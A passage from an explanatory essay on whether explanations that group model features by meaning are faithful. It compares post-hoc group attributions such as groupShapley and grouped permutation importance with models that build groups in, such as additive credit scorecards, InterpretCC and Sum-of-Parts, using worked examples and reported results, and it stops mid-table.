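# Whether explanations that group features by meaning are faithful to the model

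## What a grouped explanation is and how one is made

A grouped explanation of a machine-learning model's behaviour sorts the model's input features into a few named groups and gives each group a number for its influence on the output. For example, a bank that scores loan applications on two hundred columns of data might tell an applicant that "repayment history" counted heavily against the application and "employment" counted slightly in its favour. The model is typically a classifier, which assigns each input to one of several categories, such as "approve" or "refuse". Columns, words or phrases are typically grouped together if their names or descriptions have similar meanings.

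The usual explanation of a single output lists one number per input, which is too much to read when there are hundreds of inputs, so people group the inputs to shorten it. *groupShapley* (2021), which adapted a popular scoring method to groups, proposes cutting hundreds or thousands of entries to about half a dozen. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, also shortens the list this way, using named groups that the user supplies. Neither settles how to choose the groups, though *groupShapley* suggests sorting inputs by type or statistical dependence. Another option is to group inputs by meaning, which now takes little effort because people can use a language model to interpret the column names.

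### Features, attributions and masking

A feature is one unit the explanation refers to: a table column, a word, an image patch, or a unit inside a neural network. An attribution is a number saying how much a feature (or a group) contributed to an output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that many attribution methods share one form. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input and $x'$ for a baseline, meaning a neutral input to compare with. The explanation is then

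$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ keeps its actual value and 0 if the baseline value replaces it, $\phi_0$ is the model's output on the baseline, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. The function $g$ is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the outputs of the one under study. Replacing a feature or group with a neutral or random value to see how the output changes is called masking.

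The $\phi_i$ are most often Shapley values, which come from game theory and which the widely used SHAP software computes or approximates. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when feature $i$ is restored, taken over every order in which the features can be restored one at a time from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey's smallest example is $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), restoring the first feature in either order leaves the output at 0 and restoring the second raises it to 1, so each feature gets ½. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, $x_1$ is already at its actual value and $x_2$ gets all the credit, even though the model and the prediction are the same. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that anyone who reports attributions should report the assumptions with them.

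A second reason for grouping is that it reduces the computation needed for exact Shapley values. Computing them exactly requires the model's output for every subset of features. There are $2^d$ subsets for $d$ features, which generally makes exact computation infeasible beyond about twenty features, but six groups have only 64 subsets.

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over all inputs. A refused applicant wants a local explanation, while a regulator probably wants a global one. The two can differ because a feature that hardly matters on average may decide a particular case.

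Researchers often use the deletion and insertion tests to check an attribution list against the model. In the deletion test, they mask features one at a time, from the highest-scored down, and track the output. If the highest-scored features are the ones that affect the output most, it falls fast. The insertion test starts from a fully masked input and restores features in the same order, so a good list makes the output rise fast. Both tests can also mask or restore groups instead of single features. However, an input with half its features masked may resemble nothing the model saw in training, so the output may fall because the input is unusual rather than because the masked features mattered. One remedy is to remove the features, retrain the model, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing features at random, but this tests a different model from the one that needed explaining.

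### From feature names to weighted groups

A developer who wants to sort two hundred columns into a handful of groups starts from text that somebody has to write. In *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025), the columns have names like "producta_l1m", which a lookup table expands to average usage of product A over the last month. That system gives the raw names to a language model, which uses their suffixes and subject knowledge to sort them into broader named categories. Whoever writes the expansions does part of the grouping, because two columns with similar wording will end up close together.

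The more common route goes through embeddings. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The developer picks the embedding model and then measures closeness with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) gives the usual distance for clustering:

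$$d(e_i, e_j) = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}$$

For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the distance is 0.04. Nothing so far uses the classifier, so the distances between column descriptions would be the same even if the classifier ignored half of the columns.

Next, a clustering algorithm groups nearby vectors. The popular k-means algorithm needs the number of groups in advance, and there is rarely one right number. *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring the features inside language models, clusters the same feature descriptions into 10, 30 and 90 groups and keeps all three versions. Other algorithms determine the number from the data. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) compresses the embeddings to fewer dimensions and then applies HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and sets outliers aside.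 This puts "CPI surge" and "cost-of-living increases" in one cluster. The number of groups still depends on the settings chosen for the compression and the density search. Sometimes the choice depends on who will read the explanation. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) maps three smoking columns of a medical model to one factor, SMOKER, and four radiotherapy columns to another, but recommends finer groups for AI experts who need to debug the model.

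Each cluster then needs a name. The time-series system uses the member nearest the cluster's centre, so it named one cluster of labour-market factors "Unemployment Rate and Jobless Claims". In other systems, a person or a language model reads some of the members and writes a name. With either method, the name tends to reflect the middle of the cluster, but it also applies to members near the edge.

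The last step is to give each group a number. If a model or surrogate computes a score for each group and multiplies it by a coefficient, the coefficient is the group weight, and weight times score is the group contribution, the amount the group adds to the output. Many explanations have no group scores, so the developer has to choose a rule for combining the attributions of each group's members. *HallmarkGraph*, a classifier of tumour subtypes whose features are genes linked to the "hallmarks" of cancer, averages the absolute SHAP values of each hallmark's genes. Averaging can rank groups differently from summing. Ten genes at 0.1 each sum to 1.0, more than a lone gene at 0.5, but their average is only 0.1. The developer also chooses whether to take absolute values, which don't show whether each gene raised or lowered the output.

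### Two pipelines in use

The recommender system in *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) follows nearly all of these steps. It predicts whether a user will like, dislike or be neutral about a hotel, film or restaurant, then writes a sentence explaining why. First, a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, extracts a user need and an item feature from each review in the training data. From a hotel review that praises the "nice selection of hot and cold dishes", the need is a desire for variety in dining and the item feature is diverse food. A small embedding model turns these phrases into vectors, and k-means clusters the needs and the item features separately. The system runs k-means five times from different starting points and keeps the tightest result. An automated search of 300 trials per dataset chose 52 clusters for hotels and 90 each for films and restaurants. To name a cluster, the system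 gives the language model the five phrases nearest the cluster's centre and asks for a short descriptive title.

For each cluster, the classifier receives how often the cluster appears in the reviews of a user or item and the sum of the ratings that went with those mentions. The 52 clusters of needs and 52 clusters of item features therefore give 208 inputs. The classifier is XGBoost, a large collection of decision trees. SHAP scores the inputs for a given prediction, and the system keeps those whose scores have the largest absolute values. It then looks up the names of their clusters and passes at most five names to the language model, along with the predicted sentiment. The language model writes an explanation of 20 to 30 words.

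The clusters are the classifier's only inputs, so it necessarily uses them as units (models with built-in groups are a separate position). The language model receives the names of the clusters and the predicted sentiment, but not the signs of their SHAP values. A cluster that counted against the prediction can be listed because its SHAP value is large in magnitude, and the language model will then present it as a reason *for* the prediction, because the prediction is its only indication of direction.

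In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) show a language model two items at a time and ask it to describe, in free text, how they differ and which has more of each quality. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, then sorts the phrases into groups and names them. They had tried clustering the phrases by embedding similarity but dropped it because, in tests on synthetic cover letters, a merging threshold strict enough to recover every quality they had planted left too many near-duplicates to be usable. For those letters, they instructed the grouping model to "Group only by shared MEANING, never by how applicants might score."

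A set of 6,000 comparisons among 300 exchanges from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where users post an opinion and invite others to change it, produced 17,724 distinct phrases. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 only the phrases that came up at least ten times, and it sorted them into 45 groups. They discarded the groups that described the original post instead of the reply, a catch-all "Other" group and one singleton, which left 29. A statistical filter then removed groups whose scores could not be estimated precisely from the data, leaving 16. A reader who sees only the final 16 can't tell how many decisions produced them, although in this case the researchers fixed the filter's thresholds in advance and published them.

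Arnaudo and colleagues also use the method to audit language models that grade essays. The judge picks the better of two essays and then lists the qualities on which the winner is ahead. A statistical model writes the verdict as a weighted sum:

$$P(\text{first essay wins}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_k \sigma_k \tilde\Delta_k + \beta\Big)$$

Here $\tilde\Delta_k$ is the gap between the two essays on quality $k$ in standard units, $\beta$ is the judge's bias towards whichever essay comes first, and $\sigma_k$ is the group weight, which the researchers interpret as the importance of quality $k$ to the judge. On one set of essays, the weight of thesis control ranged from 0.94 to 1.01 across four judges from different companies, while the weight of sentence-level control ranged from 0.82 to 2.11. But $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the fitted scores over the essays in the sample, so it depends on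 the essays as well as the judge. If every essay had equally good spelling, spelling would get a weight near zero, however severely the judge would have penalised bad spelling.

### Plausible and faithful

Both pipelines produce explanations that read well but may not be true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard reference for this distinction. An explanation is plausible if it convinces human readers, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reaches its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg credit these terms to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakenly believes that the attached explanation is the model's reasoning.

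Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation is good or useful measures its plausibility, as does comparing it with what people think the right reasons are. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlighting carries no information about which words the model relied on.

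By that standard, the recommender's tests of faithfulness are weak. Sani and colleagues check that the tone of each explanation matches the predicted rating, but the prompt includes the predicted sentiment, so the tone would match even if the five cluster names were picked at random. They also check whether the explanation mentions the need and the item feature expressed in the user's actual review, which it does for 56% of needs and 24% of item features on the hotel data. These rates are higher than those of the rival systems they tried, but they measure agreement with the user's reasons, not with what drove the classifier's prediction. Neither check masks a cluster to see whether the prediction changes. The SHAP step does query the classifier, so the choice of clusters is based partly on the model's behavior, but Sani and colleagues don't test whether the explanation still reflects that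 behavior once the clusters are named and the text is written.

A third term, fidelity, falls between the two and means how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs. The essay audit has high fidelity. On held-out comparisons of essays by English learners, the weighted sum removed 80 to 84% of the squared error of a coin-flip forecast of the verdict. But high fidelity is weaker than faithfulness, because two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. The judge may reach its verdict in some other way and cite thesis control and vocabulary afterwards. The sum would still predict well, because the scores are fitted to those citations as well as to the verdicts.

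Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would be perfectly faithful, since every explanation leaves something out, and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

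### Three claims in one explanation

A loan classifier small enough to write out in full makes the question more definite. Let

$$\text{score} = 2R - 2L + S$$

where R stands for loans repaid, L for late payments and S for salary. Each is either 0 or 1, and a higher score favours approval. If a developer embeds the descriptions of the three features and clusters them by meaning, R and L go into one group, which a person or a language model would naturally call "repayment history", and S stays by itself.

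An explanation that assigns a number to "repayment history" makes three claims: that R and L belong together, that the name describes them, and that the number is their influence on the score. Each claim can be false independently of the others, though readers tend to accept or reject all three together.

The name is the easiest to overlook, because a good name feels like a discovery. *MFSI-Net*, a model that estimates the condition of people with type 2 diabetes from wearable sensors, sorts its main features into four groups, with names such as "autonomic regulation" and "circadian stability". The paper describes these names as added afterwards and not "independently validated physiological constructs". The sensor readings in a group may well go together without measuring what the name describes. Arnaudo and colleagues could measure this mismatch in their cover-letter experiment, because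 they had planted the qualities and knew the right answers. When several language models each read a sample of the letters and pooled their findings, the resulting features tracked 12 of the 16 planted qualities, but one of those 12 had the wrong name.

The number can be wrong even when the group and its name are both fine. Three smoking columns clearly belong together, and SMOKER is a fair name for them, but that doesn't settle how much smoking moved the prediction or in which direction. The answer depends on the baseline, the rule for combining the members, and what the model does with each column.

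## The case for building the groups into the model

Some researchers train a model that computes a score for each group and adds the scores up, so that they don't have to choose a baseline and a combining rule later. The explanation consists of these scores, which nobody has to estimate because the model used them to compute its output.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) make the case in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* with an example from credit scoring. A credit agency may congratulate a customer on using little credit but also warn that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. Each remark may be right about some part of the score, but the agency keeps the formula secret, so the customer can't weigh one against the other to decide whether to open more accounts. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) argues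 more generally that an explanation that doesn't match the model everywhere will sometimes be incorrect, which makes it hard to trust either the explanation or the model.

### Fixed weights in a credit model

Chen and colleagues propose a "two-layer additive risk model", which won an award in a competition held by FICO, which produces a well-known American credit score. The model predicts whether a homeowner who applied for a line of credit will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The data cover about 10,000 applicants, with 23 features each.

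The model first turns each feature into points. One feature is an outside estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness, where higher is better. An applicant gets 0.782 points of risk if the estimate is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81. Everyone whose estimate is on record also gets −1.094. An applicant with an estimate of 33 is below all four thresholds and gets 1.799 points in total, while an applicant at 73 gets 0.269. The training procedure doesn't allow negative points for the thresholds, so a better estimate can never raise the predicted risk. Chen and colleagues consider this essential for lending, partly for legal reasons.

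The features belong to named groups, which Chen and colleagues call subscales. The model computes a score for each subscale and combines these scores into the final risk. Banks have long built scorecards like this by hand. FICO's score, for example, gives 35% of the weight to payment history, 30% to amounts owed, 15% to the length of the credit history, and 10% each to new credit and the mix of credit types.

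The weights are the same for every applicant, so they form a global explanation. They also give a local one, because a refused applicant can find the subscale that added the most risk and the feature that added the most within it. Chen and colleagues report evidence that a carefully designed model of this kind can be at least as accurate as a black box on credit data. But credit bureaus had already distilled that data into 23 meaningful columns. Photographs and news articles don't come with such columns, and assigning a fixed number of points to one pixel would be meaningless.

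### Weights that change with the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, wanted to keep the readable form of a linear model on harder problems. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds the products. They let a neural network set the coefficients anew for each input, and they replaced the raw features with a small number of more meaningful quantities. With groups of features as the units, the form is

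$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta_i(x)\, h(x_{G_i})$$

where $G_i$ is the $i$-th group, $x_{G_i}$ is the part of the input that belongs to it, $h(x_{G_i})$ is the group's score and $\theta_i(x)$ is its group weight. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, call such a model a self-attributing neural network. SHAP values for a finished model also add up to the output, but there the sum describes a computation that took some other form.

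A weighted sum of group scores isn't necessarily interpretable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that if the weights $\theta(x)$ can be any function of the input, the model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no easier to interpret. Any function $F$ can be written as such a sum by giving one group with a non-zero score the weight $F(x)$ divided by that score, and giving every other group a weight of zero.

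A weight can mislead readers even in a simple case. Suppose the score is $x$ and its weight is also $x$, so the output is $x^2$. At $x = 3$, the weight is 3 and the output is 9. A reader who takes the weight as the effect of one more unit would expect an output of 12 at $x = 4$, but the actual output is 16.

Their remedy is a penalty during training:

$$\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_x^h(x)\|$$

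The first term is the model's gradient, which describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. The second is what the gradient would be if the weights stayed constant, and $J_x^h$ holds the derivatives of the scores. When the difference between the two terms is close to zero, the model behaves like a linear model around each input, and a weight describes the effect of a small change in its score. The developer uses a setting to control how much accuracy to give up for this stability.

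By definition, a self-explaining model's units must also be few and interpretable, but no penalty can enforce interpretability. On images of handwritten digits, the network learned its own units, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola described each one by the training images that activated it most. "Concept 3" seemed to go with diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens. That description is a guess from examples, much like the cluster names in other pipelines.

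*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) divides the designs that followed into five families, based on attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes and rules. Among the designs that use groups of input features, InterpretCC starts from groups that already have names, while Sum-of-Parts learns its groups during training.

### InterpretCC: a separate network for each named group

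Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts*, give each group its own "expert" network, which receives only that group's features. Another network, the gate, receives all the features and produces a weight for each group. With $G_i(x)$ for the gate's weight and $f_i$ for the expert, the output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} G_i(x)\, f_i(x_{G_i})$$

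During training every weight stays above zero, so all the experts learn. When the finished model makes a prediction, it sets weights below a threshold to exactly zero, and those groups drop out of the sum. Swamy and colleagues want to be able to tell a teacher that a prediction used only the student's regularity and video watching.

For text, the groups are the ten main classes of the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to arrange books. *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes how words are assigned to these classes. An embedding model called SentenceBERT turns each class's subheadings and each input word into vectors, and the word goes to the class with the closest match by cosine similarity. "School" matches "education", so it goes to the expert for social sciences. Since SentenceBERT encodes each word by itself, "bank" goes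 to the same expert in an article about rivers as in one about interest rates.

Another task is to predict whether students will pass an online course, using 45 features of their clicking behaviour over the first 40% of the course. Swamy and colleagues grouped these features in three ways:

- by the research papers that had used them;
- by patterns from research on learning, such as effort, regularity and proactivity;
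- by asking GPT-4, in the role of a learning scientist, to sort them into logical groups.

GPT-4 produced six groups of very unequal size. "Interaction patterns" has 23 entries, with one feature listed twice, and "assessment behaviour" has two. GPT-4 put measures of how often students interrupt videos under "video engagement", but put the frequency of pausing under "interaction patterns".

The table shows the mean and standard deviation of balanced accuracy over three training runs. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to accuracy on students who pass and accuracy on students who fail. The black box is a standard neural network for sequences.

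| Course | Black box | Grouped by paper | Grouped by learning pattern | Grouped by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signal processing | 82.8 ± 2.6 | 82.4 ± 6.3 | 82.3 ± 3.7 | 84.9 ± 7.6 |
| Geomatics | 73.0 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.2 | 81.6 ± 0.6 | 81.2 ± 1.5 |
| Household water treatment | 73.9 ± 3.8 | 78.3 ± 1.0 | 72.3 ± 2.8 | 75.1 ± 4.2 |
| African cities | 74.9 ± 5.3 | 69.9 ± 2.9 | 72.1 ± 3.7 | 71.0 ± 2.8 |

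No grouping is best on every course. GPT-4's has the highest average, 78.05, while grouping by paper averages about a point below the black box. When Swamy and colleagues compare InterpretCC with other methods, they use the best grouping for each course. This somewhat favors InterpretCC, because a developer has to choose a grouping before seeing the results. On geomatics, the choice of grouping changes accuracy by twelve points, so a grouping that is easy to understand can still make the model much less accurate.

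The grouped model also scored higher than the black box on the other datasets: 94.85% against 89.70% on breast cancer samples, 90.35% against 89.93% on news topics, 91.75% against 91.12% on the sentiment of film reviews, and 89.47% against 86.67% on synthetic data. Only the gains on breast cancer and geomatics were statistically clear, but the grouped model was never clearly worse. This is evidence against the common worry that an interpretable model must be less accurate, at least for tasks of this size.

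The group names are less reliable than the accuracy. On the news data, the gate switched on the "Language" group 18,335 times, far more often than most others, and few of those articles can have been about language. Swamy and colleagues suspect that the group contains words with no close match in the Dewey system. If so, the group's weight is exactly what the model used, but its name is wrong.

The breast cancer groups may have the same problem. Swamy and colleagues treat the 30 columns as ten measurements from each of three cell nuclei, and they name the groups accordingly. According to the dataset's documentation, its creators summarised each of the ten measurements over all the nuclei in an image, as a mean, a standard error and an average of the three largest values. If so, no group represents a "cell 3", although the earlier version of the work reports an average weight of 0.70 for it.

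Swamy and colleagues also asked 56 teachers to compare explanations of predictions about four students. The teachers rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on usefulness, trustworthiness, actionability, completeness and conciseness. Grouped InterpretCC scored 3.41 overall, about the same as a self-explaining network with learned concepts (3.38) and a little above a model with a separate network for each feature (3.20). A version of InterpretCC that selects individual features instead of groups scored highest, at 3.78. Teachers found the grouped explanations the most concise and the least complete of the four methods.

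These ratings measure plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and the teachers didn't see the model's own group scores. Swamy and colleagues made the graphs by averaging the normalised features in each group and plotting the average over the weeks of the course, which is not what the expert networks compute. A teacher who saw a falling line for "proactivity" would naturally take it as the reason for the predicted failure, but the expert network may have responded to only one of the two features in the group, or to some combination that the average doesn't show.

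### Sum-of-Parts: groups learned from the data

Swamy et al. chose groups that make sense to people. You et al. started from the properties groups need for a sum over them to be accurate, and proved that single features are sometimes not enough.

The function $x_1 x_2$ shows why separate contributions for each feature can be inaccurate. At the input (1, 1), with 0 as the baseline for each feature, removing either feature or both lowers the output by 1. Contributions $a$ and $b$ that match all three changes would need $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $a + b = 1$, which is impossible. The smallest possible total error is 1. One group that contains both features, with a contribution of 1, has no error.

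The general theorems concern two kinds of error. The deletion error is the gap between the actual change in the output when some features are removed and the sum of the contributions that involve any of those features. The insertion error is the same gap when features are added to an empty input. For a product of $d$ features, You and colleagues prove a lower bound on the total deletion error of any per-feature model, summed over all subsets of the features. For a sum of two overlapping products, they prove a lower bound on the total insertion error. They computed the bounds for up to 20 features and conjecture that both grow exponentially.

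The total error grows exponentially, but so does the number of subsets it is summed over. By the paper's fitted curve, the total deletion error for a product of 20 features is about 185,000, an average of 0.18 over roughly a million subsets. That average is lower than the 0.25 in the two-feature example. For insertion, the average at 20 features is about 0.0002. The theorems show that per-feature sums can't be exact when features interact, but they don't show that the typical error gets worse as features are added.

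The positive theorem matters more for grouped explanations. The terms of any polynomial can be sorted by the set of features they use. If there are $m$ such sets, a model that uses them as its groups can reach zero insertion and deletion error. The groups have to match the interactions in the function, and You and colleagues note that misaligned groups, or too few groups, leave errors.

This condition does not depend on similarity of meaning. Suppose a lender's rule is $R \times S$, so an applicant needs both repaid loans ($R$) and a good salary ($S$). Grouping by meaning puts $R$ with late payments and $S$ in a group of its own, which separates the two features that interact. The grouped sum then does no better than a sum over single columns.

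Sum-of-Parts therefore learns its groups. It adds two trainable parts, a group generator and a selector, to an already trained classifier called the backbone, which stays frozen. For photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, the backbone is a vision transformer and the features are square patches of the image. The generator forms up to 20 groups, which can overlap, each made of the 20% of patches that score highest for that group. The backbone then classifies the photograph once per group, with everything outside the group blacked out. The selector gives each group a weight, often exactly zero, and the model adds up the weighted outputs. The generator and selector learn from the class labels alone.

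Weiqiu You and colleagues tested the resulting model on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlines of the objects. Its error rate was 0.267, the lowest among the self-attributing models they compared. The next best, at 0.306, classifies each photograph from only the 20% of patches with the highest SHAP scores. The learned groups also overlapped with the outlined objects more than the other models' groups did. But the groups have no names, so a person has to look at a group to decide whether to call it "the dog's face".

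Sum-of-Parts had the best scores on ImageNet in both the insertion test (0.930, higher is better) and the deletion test (0.109, lower is better). On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, it had the best insertion score but the worst deletion score of twelve methods. You et al. attribute this to a bias in the deletion test. If a model recognises a flower in several parts of an image, removing one part hardly changes the output, even when the explanation is faithful.

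That is a fair defence, but it weakens the good results too. The methods in the comparison are different models, so the scores partly reflect how each model spreads its evidence. The deletion test also gives the worst possible score wherever a prediction is wrong, so it rewards accuracy. Another test checks whether the contributions add up to the model's output. Self-attributing models pass it perfectly because they produce the output by adding the contributions, so passing gives no further information about them.

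### How far the guarantee reaches

The case for built-in groups is strongest for the model that Chen and colleagues describe, where a person can follow every step from feature to output. InterpretCC and Sum-of-Parts guarantee only that the groups' contributions add up to the output. Each contribution comes from a neural network that nobody can read, and for the news and film-review tasks, each InterpretCC expert is a whole language model. An explanation can show that "repayment history" lowered a score by 2 without showing whether the cause was late payments, repaid loans, or some odd combination of the two.

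The gate is a more serious gap, because it takes in the whole input. In an extreme version of the loan example, there is one expert for repayment history and one for salary. The gate selects the repayment expert when the salary is low and the salary expert when it is high. The repayment expert always outputs −1 and the salary expert always outputs +1, whatever their inputs. An applicant with a low salary is refused, and the explanation lists repayment history as the only group used, with a weight of 1. Every number in that explanation is correct, but changing the applicant's repayment record would make no difference, and a high enough salary would reverse the decision.

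The architecture of InterpretCC does not rule this out. In their evaluation, Swamy and colleagues list the model's faithfulness as "always 100", which they infer from the design rather than measure. They acknowledge that the gate is a black box, but argue that users want to know which groups the model used and how much each one counted, and cannot act on the reasons those groups were selected. In the loan example, though, salary is the only thing the applicant could usefully change, and it affects the decision only through the gate. Swamy and colleagues add that a developer could make the gate interpretable. A simpler check would be to alter the features in the groups that the gate switched off and see whether the output changes. If it does, it is false to tell a teacher that the model used no other aspects.

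Sum-of-Parts faces a related risk. Its group generator also takes in the whole image, so it could recognise the object and encode the answer in the shape of the groups. You et al. tested for this by training separate networks to predict the class from the group masks alone. A convolutional network reached 0.10% accuracy, which is chance for 1,000 classes. On masks made from the highest-scored patches of other attribution methods, the same kind of network reached up to 13.40%.

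Their conclusion that the groups don't leak the label is a little too strong. A simple linear probe predicted the class from the masks 2.62% of the time, about 26 times the chance rate. Most of the rival methods did similarly, and some leakage is hard to avoid, since a mask that follows the outline of a giraffe reveals something about the class. Freezing the backbone also helps, because a frozen network can't learn to decode information hidden in the masks. But the probe tests only the masks. The selector sets its weights after the backbone has processed every group, so it could favour groups that support a conclusion the other groups helped to reach.

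### Weights, contributions and averages

Even where nothing leaks, the group weight is usually the wrong number to report. If an expert outputs 4 and the gate gives it a weight of 0.5, the group contributes 2 to the model's output. It also contributes 2 if the expert outputs 2 and the weight is 1. When the gate and the experts train together, both cases fit the data equally well, so the weight may double from one training run to the next while the group's contribution and the model's behaviour stay the same. InterpretCC's weights also can't be negative, so they don't show whether a group pushed the student's prediction towards passing or failing.

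Sum-of-Parts fixes the scale of the scores by freezing the backbone, but its weights can still be misleading. A group with a weight of 0.6 and a score of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a group with a weight of 0.3 and a score of 5 contributes 1.5.

In a model with fixed weights, training could move a constant from one group's contributions to another's without changing any prediction. For example, contributions of 2 and 3 give the same output as contributions of 7 and −2. The usual solution is to shift each group's contributions so that they average zero over the data, and to report the constant separately. Each contribution then measures how much the group moved this prediction compared with a typical case. This brings back a baseline, but the developer can state it once for the whole model.

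InterpretCC and Sum-of-Parts pose a further problem for a regulator who wants a global explanation, because their weights change with every input. Someone has to combine thousands of local weights into one, and the result depends on the method. If a group contributes +2 for half of all applicants and −2 for the other half, its average contribution is 0 and its average magnitude is 2. A reader needs both figures. How often a group is active is a third figure, and it can lead to a different conclusion. On the news data, the gate switched on some groups much more often than others, yet the average weights of all ten were fairly similar, between 0.10 and 0.21.

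You et al. applied Sum-of-Parts to cosmology. The model uses maps of matter in the universe to estimate the density of matter and how unevenly it is spread. Its groups often correspond to voids, which are large regions with little matter, or to dense clusters. On average, voids carried 50.7% of the weight in estimating density and 41.5% in estimating unevenness, but in many individual maps a void carried all of the weight. The averages can help a cosmologist learn which structures matter in general, but they don't reliably show how the model weighted the structures in a particular map.

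### Explaining a different model

These guarantees apply only to the new model. On ImageNet-S, the original backbone has an error rate of 0.097, while the Sum-of-Parts model built from it has an error rate of 0.267. So on at least 17% of the images, the backbone is right and the new model is wrong. For those images, the new model's explanation explains an answer that the backbone didn't give. Even where the two agree, the backbone used the whole photograph, while the new model added up answers from parts of it. The gap is smaller on MultiRC, where the error rate rises from 0.318 to 0.366.

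Supporters of built-in groups can reply that people should then replace the old model with the new one. That is reasonable for credit scoring, where Chen and colleagues found little accuracy at stake, and InterpretCC's results suggest it is also reasonable for other modest prediction tasks. For image recognition, the new model makes nearly three times as many errors, which few users would accept in exchange for an explanation. There can also be commercial obstacles. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* concedes that a company may prefer to keep its formula as a "secret sauce". A bank that has to explain why its current model refused loans last year can't do so by training a different one.

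## The case for measuring groups in a finished model

A company that wants a more explainable model may be unable to rebuild its current one because part of the system belongs to someone else. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) gives the example of a bank that feeds each customer's credit score into its own model. The score often comes from another company, which can't share its proprietary model.

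The bank can still run its own model on altered inputs. If it replaces an applicant's whole repayment history with neutral values and the score rises by 2, that rise describes how the model behaves, however it computes the score. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the measurement. The bank can also group the columns differently and measure again without retraining the model. *groupShapley* suggests trying several groupings.

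Measurement can also detect an influence that built-in group weights miss. In the loan model whose gate hid the influence of salary, replacing the low salary with a high one changes the output from −1 to +1, so the measured effect of salary is 2 instead of zero. The measurement shows how much the output depends on a group, but it doesn't show how the model combines the group's members.

There are several ways to measure a group's influence, and they can give different numbers for the same group in the same model. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when the groups in $S$ keep their actual values and the developer masks the rest, and $N$ for the set of all groups. The simplest measure masks one group $G$ and leaves everything else alone:

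$$v(N) - v(N \setminus G)$$

Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, call this the counterfactual index and warn that it can miss effects that appear only when several groups are absent. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a bad repayment history or a low salary, and an applicant has both. The bank would still refuse if only one were fixed, so the repayment and salary groups each score zero, although together they account for the whole decision.

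### Shuffling a group, or retraining without it

Grouped permutation importance applies the same idea to a whole dataset. The developer shuffles the group's columns between rows and checks how much worse the model's predictions become. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, define it as

$$\text{GPFI}_G = \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(\tilde X_G, X_{-G}), Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X), Y)\big]$$

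where $L$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, $Y$ is the correct answer, $\tilde X_G$ holds the group's shuffled columns and $X_{-G}$ holds the other columns. The columns move together, so each applicant receives some other applicant's entire repayment history. The late payments and repaid loans still fit each other, but they may not fit the applicant's salary or age, and the model may never have seen such a combination in training.

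The other option is to delete the group's columns, train a new model, and compare the two models' errors:

$$\text{LOGO}_G = \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_{-G}(X_{-G}), Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X), Y)\big]$$

Here $f_{-G}$ is the new model. Au and colleagues also define the reverse, where they train a model on one group alone and compare it with a model that always predicts the average. Retraining shows how useful a group is to the training method.

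One of their simulations shows how far the results of shuffling and retraining can differ. It has 1,000 data points and three groups of ten features. Groups 1 and 2 are nearly identical copies, and group 3 is almost unrelated to them. The signal behind groups 1 and 2 counts twice as much towards the target as the signal behind group 3. Au and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard nonlinear model, and averaged these scores over ten splits of the data:

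| Group | Shuffle the group | Retrain without it | Train on it alone |
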